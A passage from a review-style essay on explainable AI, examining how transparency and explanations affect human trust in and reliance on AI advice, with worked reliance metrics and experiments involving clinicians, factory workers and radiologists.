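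Nearly all the studies measured trust only once, with a questionnaire, after people had interacted with a robot or watched one. Participants said whether they would trust it in a risky situation, without having to take the risk. Hancock and colleagues call these data "only weakly diagnostic" of what soldiers do in the real world.

### Trust in AI

Hancock and colleagues updated their work in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2020), keeping the three groups and identifying additional predictors within them. By then, researchers had run experiments on transparency, and the update cites at least two, including one about a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers.

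*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) applied the same scheme to AI, using 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and algorithms without a body. Features of the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust significantly. So did many individual features, including the AI's reliability and some unrelated to performance, such as how human it seemed. Significance alone does not show which of these matters most. The results also predate the chatbots most people now use, so they are better treated as history than as a guide to current systems.

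A more recent meta-analysis, by Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, combines 592 effects from 120 studies in 104 articles. Yu treats transparency as a critical influence on trust and followed the meta-analysis with two experiments in which an AI assessed people's careers and recommended jobs. For these experiments, Yu divided transparency into four parts:

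- disclosure: how much the AI reveals about how or why it reached a result
- accuracy: whether the information it gives is correct
- clarity: whether people with little technical knowledge can understand that information
- personalisation: whether the information fits the person receiving it

Only disclosure is close to what most XAI researchers vary. Accuracy overlaps with performance, since an AI that gives more accurate information is usually performing better. If one meta-analyst counted accuracy as transparency and another counted it as performance, they could rank transparency and performance differently even if they agreed about every experiment.

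In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the wider literature, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) note that other researchers have suggested performance as the main driver of trust, and that trust falls quickly when an algorithm makes mistakes, especially on tasks that people consider easy. They describe the evidence on whether interpretability increases trust as mixed. They also argue that trust depends on more than performance. For example, people would distrust autonomous weapons even if they were more efficient than soldiers, largely because people see such weapons as less moral.

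### What "transparency" means to an operator

In most XAI experiments, the explanation gives a reason for a single prediction. Researchers who study robots and automation use "transparency" more broadly, for almost anything that lets an operator see what the system is doing. One influential model, Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency, has three levels. The first covers the system's current actions and goals, the second adds its reasoning, and the third adds its predictions of what will happen and how uncertain they are.

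Suppose an operator supervises several uncrewed vehicles, and the system proposes sending vehicle B to inspect a gate. A fully transparent display might show all of the following:

| Information | Example | Equivalent in an XAI experiment |
|---|---|---|
| State | B has 20% of its fuel left | Usually none |
| Intention | B will go to the north gate | The prediction, which the AI-only group also sees |
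| Reason | B is the nearest vehicle with a camera | The explanation |
| Expected outcome | B will arrive in six minutes | Usually none |
| Uncertainty | B has an 80% chance of arriving in time | A confidence score |

An average effect of transparency may combine all five, while the added effect of explanation concerns mainly the third. Uncertainty is a particular problem because it is part of transparency in this literature, but Haag counted predictions with confidence scores as AI-only support. If a display raised trust or accuracy by showing uncertainty, the gain would count in favour of transparency in a meta-analysis from this literature but would be part of the baseline in Haag's.

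State information can also help without explaining anything. An operator who sees that B is short of fuel can reject the proposal without knowing why the system chose B, because the display has supplied a missing fact. In a typical XAI experiment, participants already have the facts of the case, and a list of feature weights only shows how the model used them. A large benefit of transparency in a control room is therefore weak evidence that feature attributions will help a loan officer. The small average effect of explanations in Haag's meta-analysis is also no reason to withhold state information, such as a vehicle's fuel level, from operators.

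### Performance, workload and situation awareness

Researchers who study automation transparency often measure both how well operators perform and how much they trust the system. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara's review for Australia's defence science organisation, covers performance, response time, workload and situation awareness, among other outcomes. Situation awareness is knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

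van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 controlled experiments relevant to safety-critical work. Participants responded to a system's proposals, supervised it or only monitored it. The overall trend favoured transparency. Situation awareness and performance tended to improve without extra mental workload when people responded to proposals or supervised the system. However, the results varied with the task, the type of system and how far designers had built the extra information into the main display.

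The improvement in situation awareness does not show that operators will make better decisions. Researchers often measure situation awareness by asking participants questions such as where a vehicle is heading. If the transparent display shows the destination and the ordinary one does not, participants with the transparent display will answer that question better. Showing the destination is still useful if the operator needs to know it.

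Transparency's effect on workload is harder to predict. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* (2021) gives reasons to expect either an increase or a decrease. A robot that tells people why something on the road is abnormal saves them from guessing, but long descriptions and complicated animations take effort to follow. The amount of information therefore matters as well as its content, and an experiment that adds a short status message is weak evidence for what happens when a robot gives a page of reasons.

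A trend in a systematic review also differs from an average effect. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi considered the existing narrative reviews inadequate and statistically pooled the results of ten studies, but could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Other reviews, including the meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, have linked transparency to more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or a higher perceived workload.

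These findings are compatible, because ten varied studies can easily miss a real benefit. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.4 and each study has a standard error of 0.3. The standard error of the average is then

√((0.4² + 0.3²) / 10) = 0.16

and the average would have to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant. A benefit of 0.2 would be worth having, but a meta-analysis of this size would usually miss it. Rajabiyazdi's result is still a good reason not to treat the favourable trend as an established average gain.

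### Does performance matter more than transparency?

The correlation of 0.34 between robot performance and trust is hard to compare with the 0.2 that Atf and Lewis found for explainability, because the two averages come from different studies, with different machines, tasks and questionnaires. The first is also an average of five studies whose results vary widely. Rehman's survey allows a better comparison, because the same people rated both how accurate the system was and how well they understood it. Accuracy was only a somewhat stronger predictor of trust than understanding.

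Ross's dissertation allows a comparison within one project, where group differences average 0.71 for reliability but only 0.06 for the type of robot. Similar evidence about transparency would have to come from experiments that randomly vary both reliability and transparency and measure trust the same way for everyone.

The result would still depend on how much the researchers changed each predictor. Suppose that trust rises by 0.02 standard deviations for every percentage point of accuracy, and by 0.2 when the system shows its reasons. Researchers who compare a system that is 60% accurate with one that is 90% accurate will find an effect of 0.6, three times the effect of showing reasons. If they compare 85% with 90%, they will find an effect of 0.1, half the effect of showing reasons. The first comparison might suit a laboratory, but a designer with a finished product is more likely to face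 the second.

Questionnaires can also inflate the correlation between performance and trust. Everett and colleagues point out that many trust scales include questions about a system's capabilities, such as "Is ChatGPT reliable?" If a researcher correlates perceived reliability with the total score on such a scale, part of the correlation is between two answers to much the same question. In a scale of five uncorrelated questions with equal variance, each answer would correlate with the total at 1/√5, or 0.45, which is higher than the 0.34 for robot performance. The questions in real scales are related, so the figure will differ, but the overlap alone can produce a substantial correlation.

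The averages also favour performance because effects with opposite signs cancel. Better reliability should nearly always raise trust, so its effects mostly have the same sign, whereas other features can raise or lower trust. In the experiment by Tsui and colleagues, the six effects of robot type range from −0.94 to 0.42 and average −0.27, but their average size is 0.54 when signs are ignored. The effects of robot behaviour average 0.74 with signs and 0.82 without. Ignoring signs exaggerates small effects, because chance errors no longer cancel, but the signed average clearly understates how much the type of robot mattered.

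Hancock and colleagues themselves say the aim should be calibration, meaning that people's view of what a robot can do matches what it can actually do. An average effect on trust cannot show whether transparency achieves this, because transparency ought to lower trust in a system that is about to make a mistake. If a display raises trust by 0.4 when the system is right and lowers it by 0.4 when it is wrong, its average effect over equal numbers of both cases is zero, the same as that of a display that everyone ignores.

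## Reviews of reliance on correct and incorrect advice

People's reliance on an AI is calibrated if they follow its correct advice and overrule its wrong advice. Three recent reviews of experiments that measured this find little sign that explanations generally help people reject wrong advice, and they describe several experiments in which people with explanations accepted more wrong advice. These conclusions come from reading and counting studies, because nobody seems to have pooled the effect of explanations on how often people accept wrong advice or reject correct advice.

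### Measures of reliance

In a hypothetical two-choice task with 100 cases, the AI gets 80 right. Participants answer alone, see the AI's advice and can then change their answer. Without explanations, they end up following 85% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they follow 90% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice.

Some measures also depend on the first answers. Suppose that participants initially get 70% of cases right, whether or not the AI is right about them, and that they never abandon an answer the AI agrees with. The measures then come out as follows:

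| Measure | Formula | AI-only | Explained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | final answers that match the AI's / all cases | 78% | 86% |
| Switching | changes to the AI's answer / first answers that differed from it | 42% | 63% |
| Over-reliance (*o*) | wrong advice followed / all wrong advice | 50% | 70% |
| Under-reliance (1 − *r*) | right advice rejected / all right advice | 15% | 10% |
| Relative AI reliance | wrong first answers corrected after right advice / wrong first answers that met right advice | 50% | 67% |
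| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept despite wrong advice / right first answers that met wrong advice | 71% | 43% |
| Accuracy | right final answers / all cases | 78% | 78% |

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) lists the weaknesses of measuring reliance by agreement or switching. Agreement cannot show whether the AI influenced a participant, who may already have had the same answer. Switching shows influence, but a change for the worse counts the same as a change for the better.

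Over-reliance is measured on wrong advice and under-reliance on right advice. However, someone who made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice still counts as over-reliant, so difficult cases can raise measured over-reliance even if the AI has no influence. The two relative measures avoid this by counting only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first, but few such cases remain. With 50 cases instead of 100, relative self-reliance would be based on about seven answers per person.

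### The same accuracy with different reliance

Accuracy in the example is 78% in both groups:

AI-only: 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.68 + 0.10 = 0.78

explained AI: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78

In every hundred cases, explanations led people to accept four more pieces of correct advice and four more pieces of incorrect advice. Mean accuracy was the same with and without explanations, so a meta-analysis of accuracy would show zero effect, as it would if everyone had ignored the explanations.

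The difference would matter if the AI's accuracy changed. If it fell to 60% and people kept following advice at the same rates, their accuracy would be 71% without explanations and 66% with them. If it rose to 90%, their accuracy would be 81.5% without explanations and 84% with them. The same change in reliance can therefore raise people's accuracy in one experiment and lower it in another, which may explain some of the variation in the accuracy meta-analyses.

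A positive average is ambiguous too. Suppose that explanations make people follow all advice more often, by the same amount *d*, whether it is right or wrong. Then

change in accuracy = a × d − (1 − a) × d = (2a − 1) × d

If an AI is right 75% of the time, following its advice 2 percentage points more often raises accuracy by 1 percentage point. That is about the average gain in Haag's meta-analysis, and people could achieve it without getting better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

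Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. People followed more of the right advice (74.6% instead of 69.9%) and slightly more of the wrong advice (62.3% instead of 60.0%). Only the first increase was statistically significant, but the two increases did not differ significantly. If both had been 4.7 points, accuracy would still have risen by 2.4 points because the AI was usually right, so greater willingness to follow the AI could explain most of the gain.

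The gain was still real, because participants had good reason to follow this AI more often. Across all conditions, they rejected correct advice in 20.8% of decisions and accepted incorrect advice in 15.3%. The same explanations would be riskier with a less accurate AI.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's recommendation over one's own judgement, even when better information is available. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments on it and concluded that explanations are often not enough to reduce it and sometimes make it worse. They report that Vered and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reinforced unwarranted trust. Cecil and colleagues (2024) found that complex explanations of advice about job candidates increased mental effort and made the information harder to process.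 Jacobs and colleagues (2021) found that very simple explanations were particularly misleading when the AI was wrong.

The review is less comprehensive than its total of 19,774 participants suggests. A single experiment on identifying aircraft accounts for 9,000 of them, and the review lists it as testing AI recommendations, with no mention of explanations. Romeo and Conti also excluded conference papers, where much of the research on explanations appears. And because they selected studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, they may have missed experiments in which explanations mainly helped people accept correct advice.

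Müller's (2024) review, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, includes conference papers and covers 68 studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's prediction. Müller cites five publications in which the maps increased agreement with the AI without making people more accurate. In one of them, by Cau and colleagues (2023), people with saliency maps agreed more with low-confidence predictions and less with high-confidence ones, which is the opposite of what a designer would want.

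Saliency maps often helped with wrong predictions when the task was about the AI itself, such as predicting its answer or finding out whether it relied on an irrelevant part of the image. That help is useful to developers looking for faults, but these are only proxy tasks for ordinary users.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured over-reliance, under-reliance or similar outcomes. Its summary of what influences appropriate reliance lists both feature-based and example-based explanations under "No Effect". That entry rests on only four publications, whose results the review did not average. The entry also omits some of the more favourable evidence. The summary instead lists the experiment from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) under cognitive effort and task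 difficulty. A 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues on explanations of hotel-review judgements is among the 22 but missing from the summary.

The evidence shows that designers cannot count on explanations to reduce over-reliance, but it does not support a general claim that explanations have no effect on it. The reviews share some experiments, including the one by Vasconcelos and colleagues, so their agreement is not entirely independent confirmation.

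### Rejecting right advice

Researchers have studied under-reliance less than over-reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance. Measuring only over-reliance can make explanations look worse than they are. If explanations make people more willing to follow the AI, the experiment will count the additional incorrect advice they accept but not the additional correct advice.

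The missing experiment by Schemmer and colleagues found such a benefit. According to Mishra and colleagues, feature-importance explanations led participants to adopt more of the correct advice while still rejecting at least as much of the incorrect advice.

Müller reports a similar pattern for saliency maps, which helped people classify images only when the AI was right. This is plausible, since a map for a correct prediction usually points to the relevant part of the image, while a map for a wrong one may draw attention away from it. But the evidence is thin, because only one of the five publications that Müller cites tested people who saw the maps while making their own decisions. In two of the others, people predicted the AI's answers, and in the remaining two, the maps were used to teach people to recognise categories.

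### Why there is no pooled estimate

A 2012 review of automation bias by Goddard and colleagues found, in a pooled estimate, that wrong advice from medical decision aids raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This estimate cannot show whether an explanation would increase or reduce that harm.

Estimating the effect of explanations on reliance would require each experiment to report over-reliance and under-reliance rates for two groups, one given AI advice alone and one also given explanations. Many papers report only overall accuracy. Only nine of the 68 studies in Müller's review measured agreement with the AI, and only about half reported any statistical analysis of performance.

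Papers that report "over-reliance" may define it differently. Raees and Papangelis give two definitions. In one, it means ending up with the AI's wrong answer, whatever the person thought at first. In the other, it is the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones, divided by the number of initial disagreements. For the AI-only group in the example above, the first definition gives 50% and the second gives 4/38, or 11%. A third measure, the share of right first answers that people gave up after wrong advice, gives 4/14, or 29%. Averaging such figures from different papers in a meta-analysis would produce a meaningless number.

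Some of the missing rates can be worked out. In a two-choice task, accuracy, agreement and the AI's own accuracy (*a*) are enough:

r = (accuracy + agreement − (1 − a)) / 2a

o = (agreement − accuracy + (1 − a)) / 2(1 − a)

These formulas return the original 90% and 70% for the explained-AI group in the example. A reviewer could use them on any two-choice experiment that reports all three figures.

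The standard errors are harder to recover, because they depend on how much each rate varies between people. Each person's rates can also be very imprecise. For example, participants in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues judged 16 cars and saw wrong advice on only about four. A reliable meta-analysis would therefore probably need the original answers, case by case.

### Opposing effects in the price-classification experiment

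One reason for small average effects could be that explanations make people both more critical of an AI and more trusting of it. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for both effects in one experiment. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants could change their first answer after seeing the AI's prediction, and 102 of them also saw a SHAP explanation. Participants never learned whether their answers were right.

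The model was originally 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until it was right only half the time. On average, each participant changed 0.6 wrong answers to right ones and 1.0 right answers to wrong ones after seeing the advice.

Afterwards, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent it seemed and how far it was responsible for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how perceived clarity was connected to giving up right answers for wrong advice:

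| Path from perceived clarity to accepting wrong advice | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.26 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.21 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | 0.22 |
| Total | 0.17 |

Overall, people who found the AI's reasoning clearer accepted more wrong advice. They also tended to trust the AI more and hold it more responsible, and both of these were associated with accepting more wrong advice. Among people with equal trust in the AI and the same view of its responsibility, those who found its reasoning clearer accepted less wrong advice.

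This is a plausible account of how an explanation could both help and mislead the same person, but it rests on correlations with participants' ratings, not on random assignment. Participants gave these ratings after the task, so someone who had often switched to the AI's answer might have rated it as competent to justify switching.

The beneficial path, from greater perceived clarity to less acceptance of wrong advice, is especially uncertain. It was barely significant (p = 0.045), and the simple correlation between clarity and accepting wrong advice is positive, at 0.14. The relationship becomes negative only after adjusting for trust and responsibility, which correlate with clarity at 0.77 and 0.63, so the effects of the three are hard to separate.

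The published correlations imply that, in the randomised comparison, people given explanations accepted about 0.3 more pieces of wrong advice over the twelve cars than people without them, and corrected about 0.1 more of their own mistakes. Neither difference would be statistically significant. The experiment therefore suggests a mechanism worth testing but does not show that explanations increased over-reliance.

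### Do explanations persuade people or help them check?

Researchers disagree about what people do with an explanation. Vered and colleagues argue that users may take it as an endorsement of the AI instead of examining it. If so, explanations should lead people to follow both correct and incorrect advice more often. Fok and Weld (2023), as summarised by Müller, argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's prediction. When people can verify it, they should follow correct advice more often and incorrect advice less often.

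The experiments in which people agreed with the AI more often without becoming more accurate favour the persuasion view, as does another part of the experiment by Mishra and colleagues. Some participants saw the AI's separate verdicts from the car's photographs and from its specifications, in addition to its overall verdict. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether these two verdicts agreed or not. Participants who saw them followed right advice more often (74.7% instead of 69.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% instead of 41.9%). The increase in following occurred when the two verdicts agreed, so participants seem to have wrongly taken this agreement as a sign that the AI was right.

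The best support for the checking view comes from Vasconcelos and colleagues, who tested 731 people on mazes. Romeo and Conti report that the team found explanations can reduce over-reliance under certain conditions, and argued that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against its benefit. An explanation that is easy to use is most useful when the task is hard. Checking whether a proposed route through a maze hits a wall takes much less effort than finding a route from scratch.

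Many common explanations do not offer such a shortcut. From a chart showing that mileage lowered a car's estimated price, a buyer cannot tell whether it lowered the price by the right amount. Saliency maps have a similar limitation because they show where the relevant parts of an image are but not how the model used them. They may still help when location matters most. In one experiment Müller describes, one kind of map helped experienced chess players choose moves, but two other kinds led them to choose worse moves.

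In a study of 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice about meals. Some had to answer first, some had to wait for the advice and some had to ask for it. These participants accepted less wrong advice than people who only saw explanations, and did about as well when the AI was right. But they liked the systems less and found them more demanding. This suggests that people over-rely on AI partly because they are reluctant to make the effort to check its advice, a reluctance that better explanations may not overcome.

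Asking people for a first answer before showing them the advice also complicates the measurement of over-reliance. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis did this, and it is one of the methods Buçinca and colleagues used to reduce over-reliance. People may therefore accept more wrong advice from a product that shows its prediction immediately than they do in these experiments.

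The checking view fits more of the results because it can also account for persuasion. When people cannot or do not check an explanation, it may mainly make the AI look competent. A direct test would randomly assign people to explanations they can verify from the case in front of them or to equally long ones they cannot, and would include enough wrong advice to measure over-reliance precisely.

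## Studies of clinicians and other professionals

Most participants in the experiments described so far were lay people making judgements unrelated to their jobs. Professionals might benefit more from an explanation, because they know enough to tell whether it makes sense, or less, because they already know most of what it tells them. In several controlled experiments, explanations raised professionals' accuracy by clearly more than the roughly one percentage point implied by Haag's average. But reviews of studies with clinicians report more mixed results, and hardly any of the evidence comes from decisions that affected a patient.

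### Three reviews of clinicians

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found ten studies of how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, 19 of which examined explanations. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of predictions about medical images. All three teams counted results instead of averaging them:

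| Review | Outcome | Studies | Better or higher | No effect | Mixed | Worse or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Trust | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Jackson and colleagues | Trust and similar attitudes | 10 | 4 | 3 | – | 3 |
| Ud Din and colleagues | Trust | 33 | 24 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Jackson and colleagues | Performance | 13 | 5 | 6 | – | 2 |
| Ud Din and colleagues | Decisions | 34 | 23 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

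Explanations improved decisions in about two thirds of the studies in one review and in well under half in the other. Part of the gap probably arises because Ud Din and colleagues included studies that compared explained AI with no AI. In one study they counted as positive, a team that included Guo and Hamarneh asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. The neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted what had influenced its prediction. The explanation accounted for 0.8 points of the six-point gain, and that difference was not statistically significant.

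The studies also differed in size. Jackson and colleagues left out studies with fewer than 30 participants, whereas the median study of medical images had ten clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of their studies as having a high risk of bias and eight as having a low risk.

The counts for trust should also be interpreted cautiously. The largest of the five positive studies in the review by Rosenbacke and colleagues found that physicians were more inclined to trust an AI if they perceived its results as more explainable. This is another correlation between perceptions and has the weaknesses already described for such surveys. Another of the five did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. An experiment with 223 physicians found no effect on trust.

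A more recent experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found a clear increase in trust. Clinicians rated their trust in each diagnosis, first without an explanation and later with one, and their ratings were 17.5% higher with explanations. But they trusted the explained diagnoses about equally whether the AI's confidence was high or low (average ratings of 6.95 and 6.96), so they do not seem to have treated low confidence as a warning.

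The reviews also contain direct evidence of over-reliance. Jackson and colleagues describe three studies in which explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Only six of the studies of medical images explicitly tested whether explanations reduce this risk. Two found that they did, and both used designs meant to make clinicians question the AI. Two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of predictions that the researchers knew were wrong.

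Meta-analyses of diagnostic accuracy usually compare clinicians working with and without AI, so they do not isolate the effect of explanations. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies. With AI, the share of cancers that clinicians detected rose from 66% to 79%, and the share of patients without cancer whom they correctly cleared rose from 82% to 87%. Nobody seems to have pooled the added effect of explanations among clinicians, so the best evidence comes from individual experiments.

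### Factory workers and radiologists with heatmaps

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments that isolate the effect of the explanation. In the first, all 48 workers available on one shift at a Siemens electronics factory inspected 200 product images and approved or rejected each product, as they do in their jobs. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless product for comparison and a quality score from the AI between 0 and 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking where the AI detected a possible defect.

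In the second experiment, 113 US radiologists each looked at 50 chest X-rays and decided whether any lung lesion was visible. They too received a score, with or without a heatmap.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: how many of the defective products (or X-rays with lesions) a person identified, and how many of the others they correctly passed. Because the researchers published the average and the first share, one can work out the second:

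| | AI-only | Explained AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Workers: defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Workers: good products passed | 95.2% | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Radiologists: lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Radiologists: clear X-rays passed | 67.8% | 77.2% | 93.0% |

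Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points for the workers (95% confidence interval about 3 to 12) and by 4.7 for the radiologists (about 1 to 8). According to the abstract, the workers' median error rate fell five-fold. Their mean error rate fell about three-fold, from 11.4% to 3.7%. Neither group took significantly longer with heatmaps.

Hedges' g, calculated from the published standard errors, is roughly 1.0 for the workers and 0.5 for the radiologists. Based on Haag's figures, most effects should lie between about −0.35 and 0.53. The radiologists' effect is near the top of that range, and the workers' is far above it.

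The two groups improved in different ways. Workers with heatmaps followed more of the correct predictions (98.6%, compared with 93.5% without them) and overruled more of the wrong ones (96.9%, compared with 86.4%). Few experiments have found this pattern, which is what appropriate reliance should look like.

Radiologists with heatmaps also followed more correct predictions (82.1% instead of 72.4%), but they overruled fewer wrong ones (50.8% instead of 57.7%). They became more willing to follow the AI in general. Using the formula for accuracy from the earlier sections, with *a* as the share of cases the AI gets right, the change is

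a × 9.7 − (1 − a) × 6.9

which is positive as long as the AI is right more than about 42% of the time. So the radiologists gained overall, but the heatmaps did not make them better at catching the AI's mistakes, which Senoner and colleagues had expected.

### Why the benefit was so clear

One likely reason is that participants without heatmaps ignored a lot of good advice. Workers who saw only the score did 7 points worse than if they had accepted all the AI's verdicts, and the radiologists did 3 points worse. Following such an accurate AI more often was bound to help more than it would in the many online experiments where the AI is right only 70% or 75% of the time.

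A heatmap on a circuit board is also unusually easy to check. The workers spent about five seconds on each image. If the map marks one corner, a worker can compare that corner with the picture of the faultless product and see whether a component is missing. The result fits the view that explanations help when they make a prediction easier to verify.

The neurosurgeons gained little from their heatmaps, perhaps because they could already see the tumour and needed to judge how aggressive it was. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a study of heatmaps on mammograms. The researchers suggest that radiologists may misread the patterns, give too much weight to the AI's confidence, or rely on mental shortcuts when short of time.

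Expertise may also have mattered, since a worker who knows the product can tell a real defect from a speck of dust. But Senoner and colleagues did not give the same images to lay people, so their experiments cannot show how much of the benefit came from expertise. The experiments also had no unaided group. Participants with heatmaps scored slightly above the AI alone, but one can't call this synergy without knowing how well they would have done by themselves.

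### The brain-scan experiment and other recent trials

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) studied a larger group of clinicians in the preprint *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, and *The Lancet Digital Health* published the experiment in 2026. The 125 participants, from ten countries, looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan three times, in separate sessions and in random order: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan.

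This design can isolate the effect of the explanation, because the second and third conditions differ only in the annotations. The best-known result comes from *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), which reports an odds ratio of 1.84 for accuracy (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). If unaided participants judged 80% of scans correctly, that would raise their accuracy to 88%. But this result does not isolate the effect of the explanation, because it compares annotated advice with no AI at all. It also excludes the cases where the AI was wrong.

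Gaube and colleagues attribute better performance and less under-reliance to the annotations, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. They also conclude that rejecting correct advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice. Correct advice was much more common, which helps explain this result. According to Yesil, the AI was right 80% of the time, so each participant saw about 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones. Rejecting 10% of the correct predictions would cause as many mistakes as accepting 40% of the wrong ones. With a less accurate AI, accepting wrong advice could easily do more harm.

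Three other recent experiments compared explanations with predictions alone:

- *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) tested 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with predictions and 82.7% with explanations (P = 0.013). Measured against the spread of scores between dermatologists, this is a g of about 0.24.
- MCML (2026), the Munich Center for Machine Learning, describes a randomised experiment in which 101 radiologists worked with a language model. Spitzer (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning improved diagnosis by 7.2% over the model's answer alone (P = 0.040) and by 9.7% over a list of possible diagnoses. The list was therefore no better than having no explanation.
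- *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) asked participants to recognise genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. One group saw predictions with probabilities, and the other also saw which parts of the face had influenced the AI. The support had little effect on overall diagnostic performance.

Together with the experiments on factory workers, chest X-rays and brain tumours, these results suggest that explanations can improve professionals' performance on visual tasks by several percentage points. However, these experiments are not a representative sample, and Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which explanations made clinicians less accurate than unexplained AI did. Haag excluded experiments in which each participant worked under more than one condition, so Haag's average would not have included the experiments with dermatologists, neurosurgeons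 or brain scans.

### Experts, realistic cases and real consequences

Researchers often describe experiments like these as realistic, which can mean three things. The participants may be experts. The materials may be genuine scans and the tools people use at work. Or the decisions may have real consequences, so that a mistake delays someone's treatment or sends a faulty product to a customer. An experiment can easily have expert participants and realistic materials even though its decisions have no real consequences.

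In the factory experiment, workers did a simulated version of their own job under a realistic time limit, but the researchers already knew the right answer for every image. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), the physicians knew that their diagnoses would not affect anyone's treatment, and the paper acknowledges that this may have changed how much they relied on the advice.

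It is hard to say how real consequences would change the results. A radiologist who could miss a real bleed might check an explanation more carefully, or might follow the AI because that is easier to defend afterwards. Some professional caution seems to carry over into experiments. The radiologists with chest X-rays found 90.4% of lesions in both groups while raising many false alarms, which Senoner and colleagues attribute to the more serious consequences of missing a lesion. Interruptions, fatigue and legal liability are harder to reproduce.

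Very few studies have observed decisions made in real practice. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, of which 26 were surveys, 17 took place in simulated settings and two took place in clinical practice. In 12 studies, researchers simulated the AI and decided what advice it gave. Ud Din and colleagues identify only one real-time deployment among their 51 studies. Emergency physicians in that study received predictions with heatmaps while treating patients and did not change their diagnoses. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not count decisions made in real practice separately, and the ten studies in their summary table are mostly surveys, interviews and image-reading exercises.

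EMJ's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* describes a study of live practice that did not test explanations. Radiologists at a medical centre used AI to look for bleeding on 9,954 head scans, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy or speed up their reports. In the brain-scan experiment, where the task was much the same, correct AI advice with annotations clearly helped. The AI and the clinicians were different, so consequences may not explain the different results, but improvements found in an experiment are not guaranteed to carry over to practice.

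### Does expertise change what explanations add?

Researchers have often studied expertise, but mostly to learn who benefits from AI in general. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, nine studies found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more. Experts generally have less to gain because they make fewer mistakes on their own. These counts do not show whether adding explanations helps one group more than the other.

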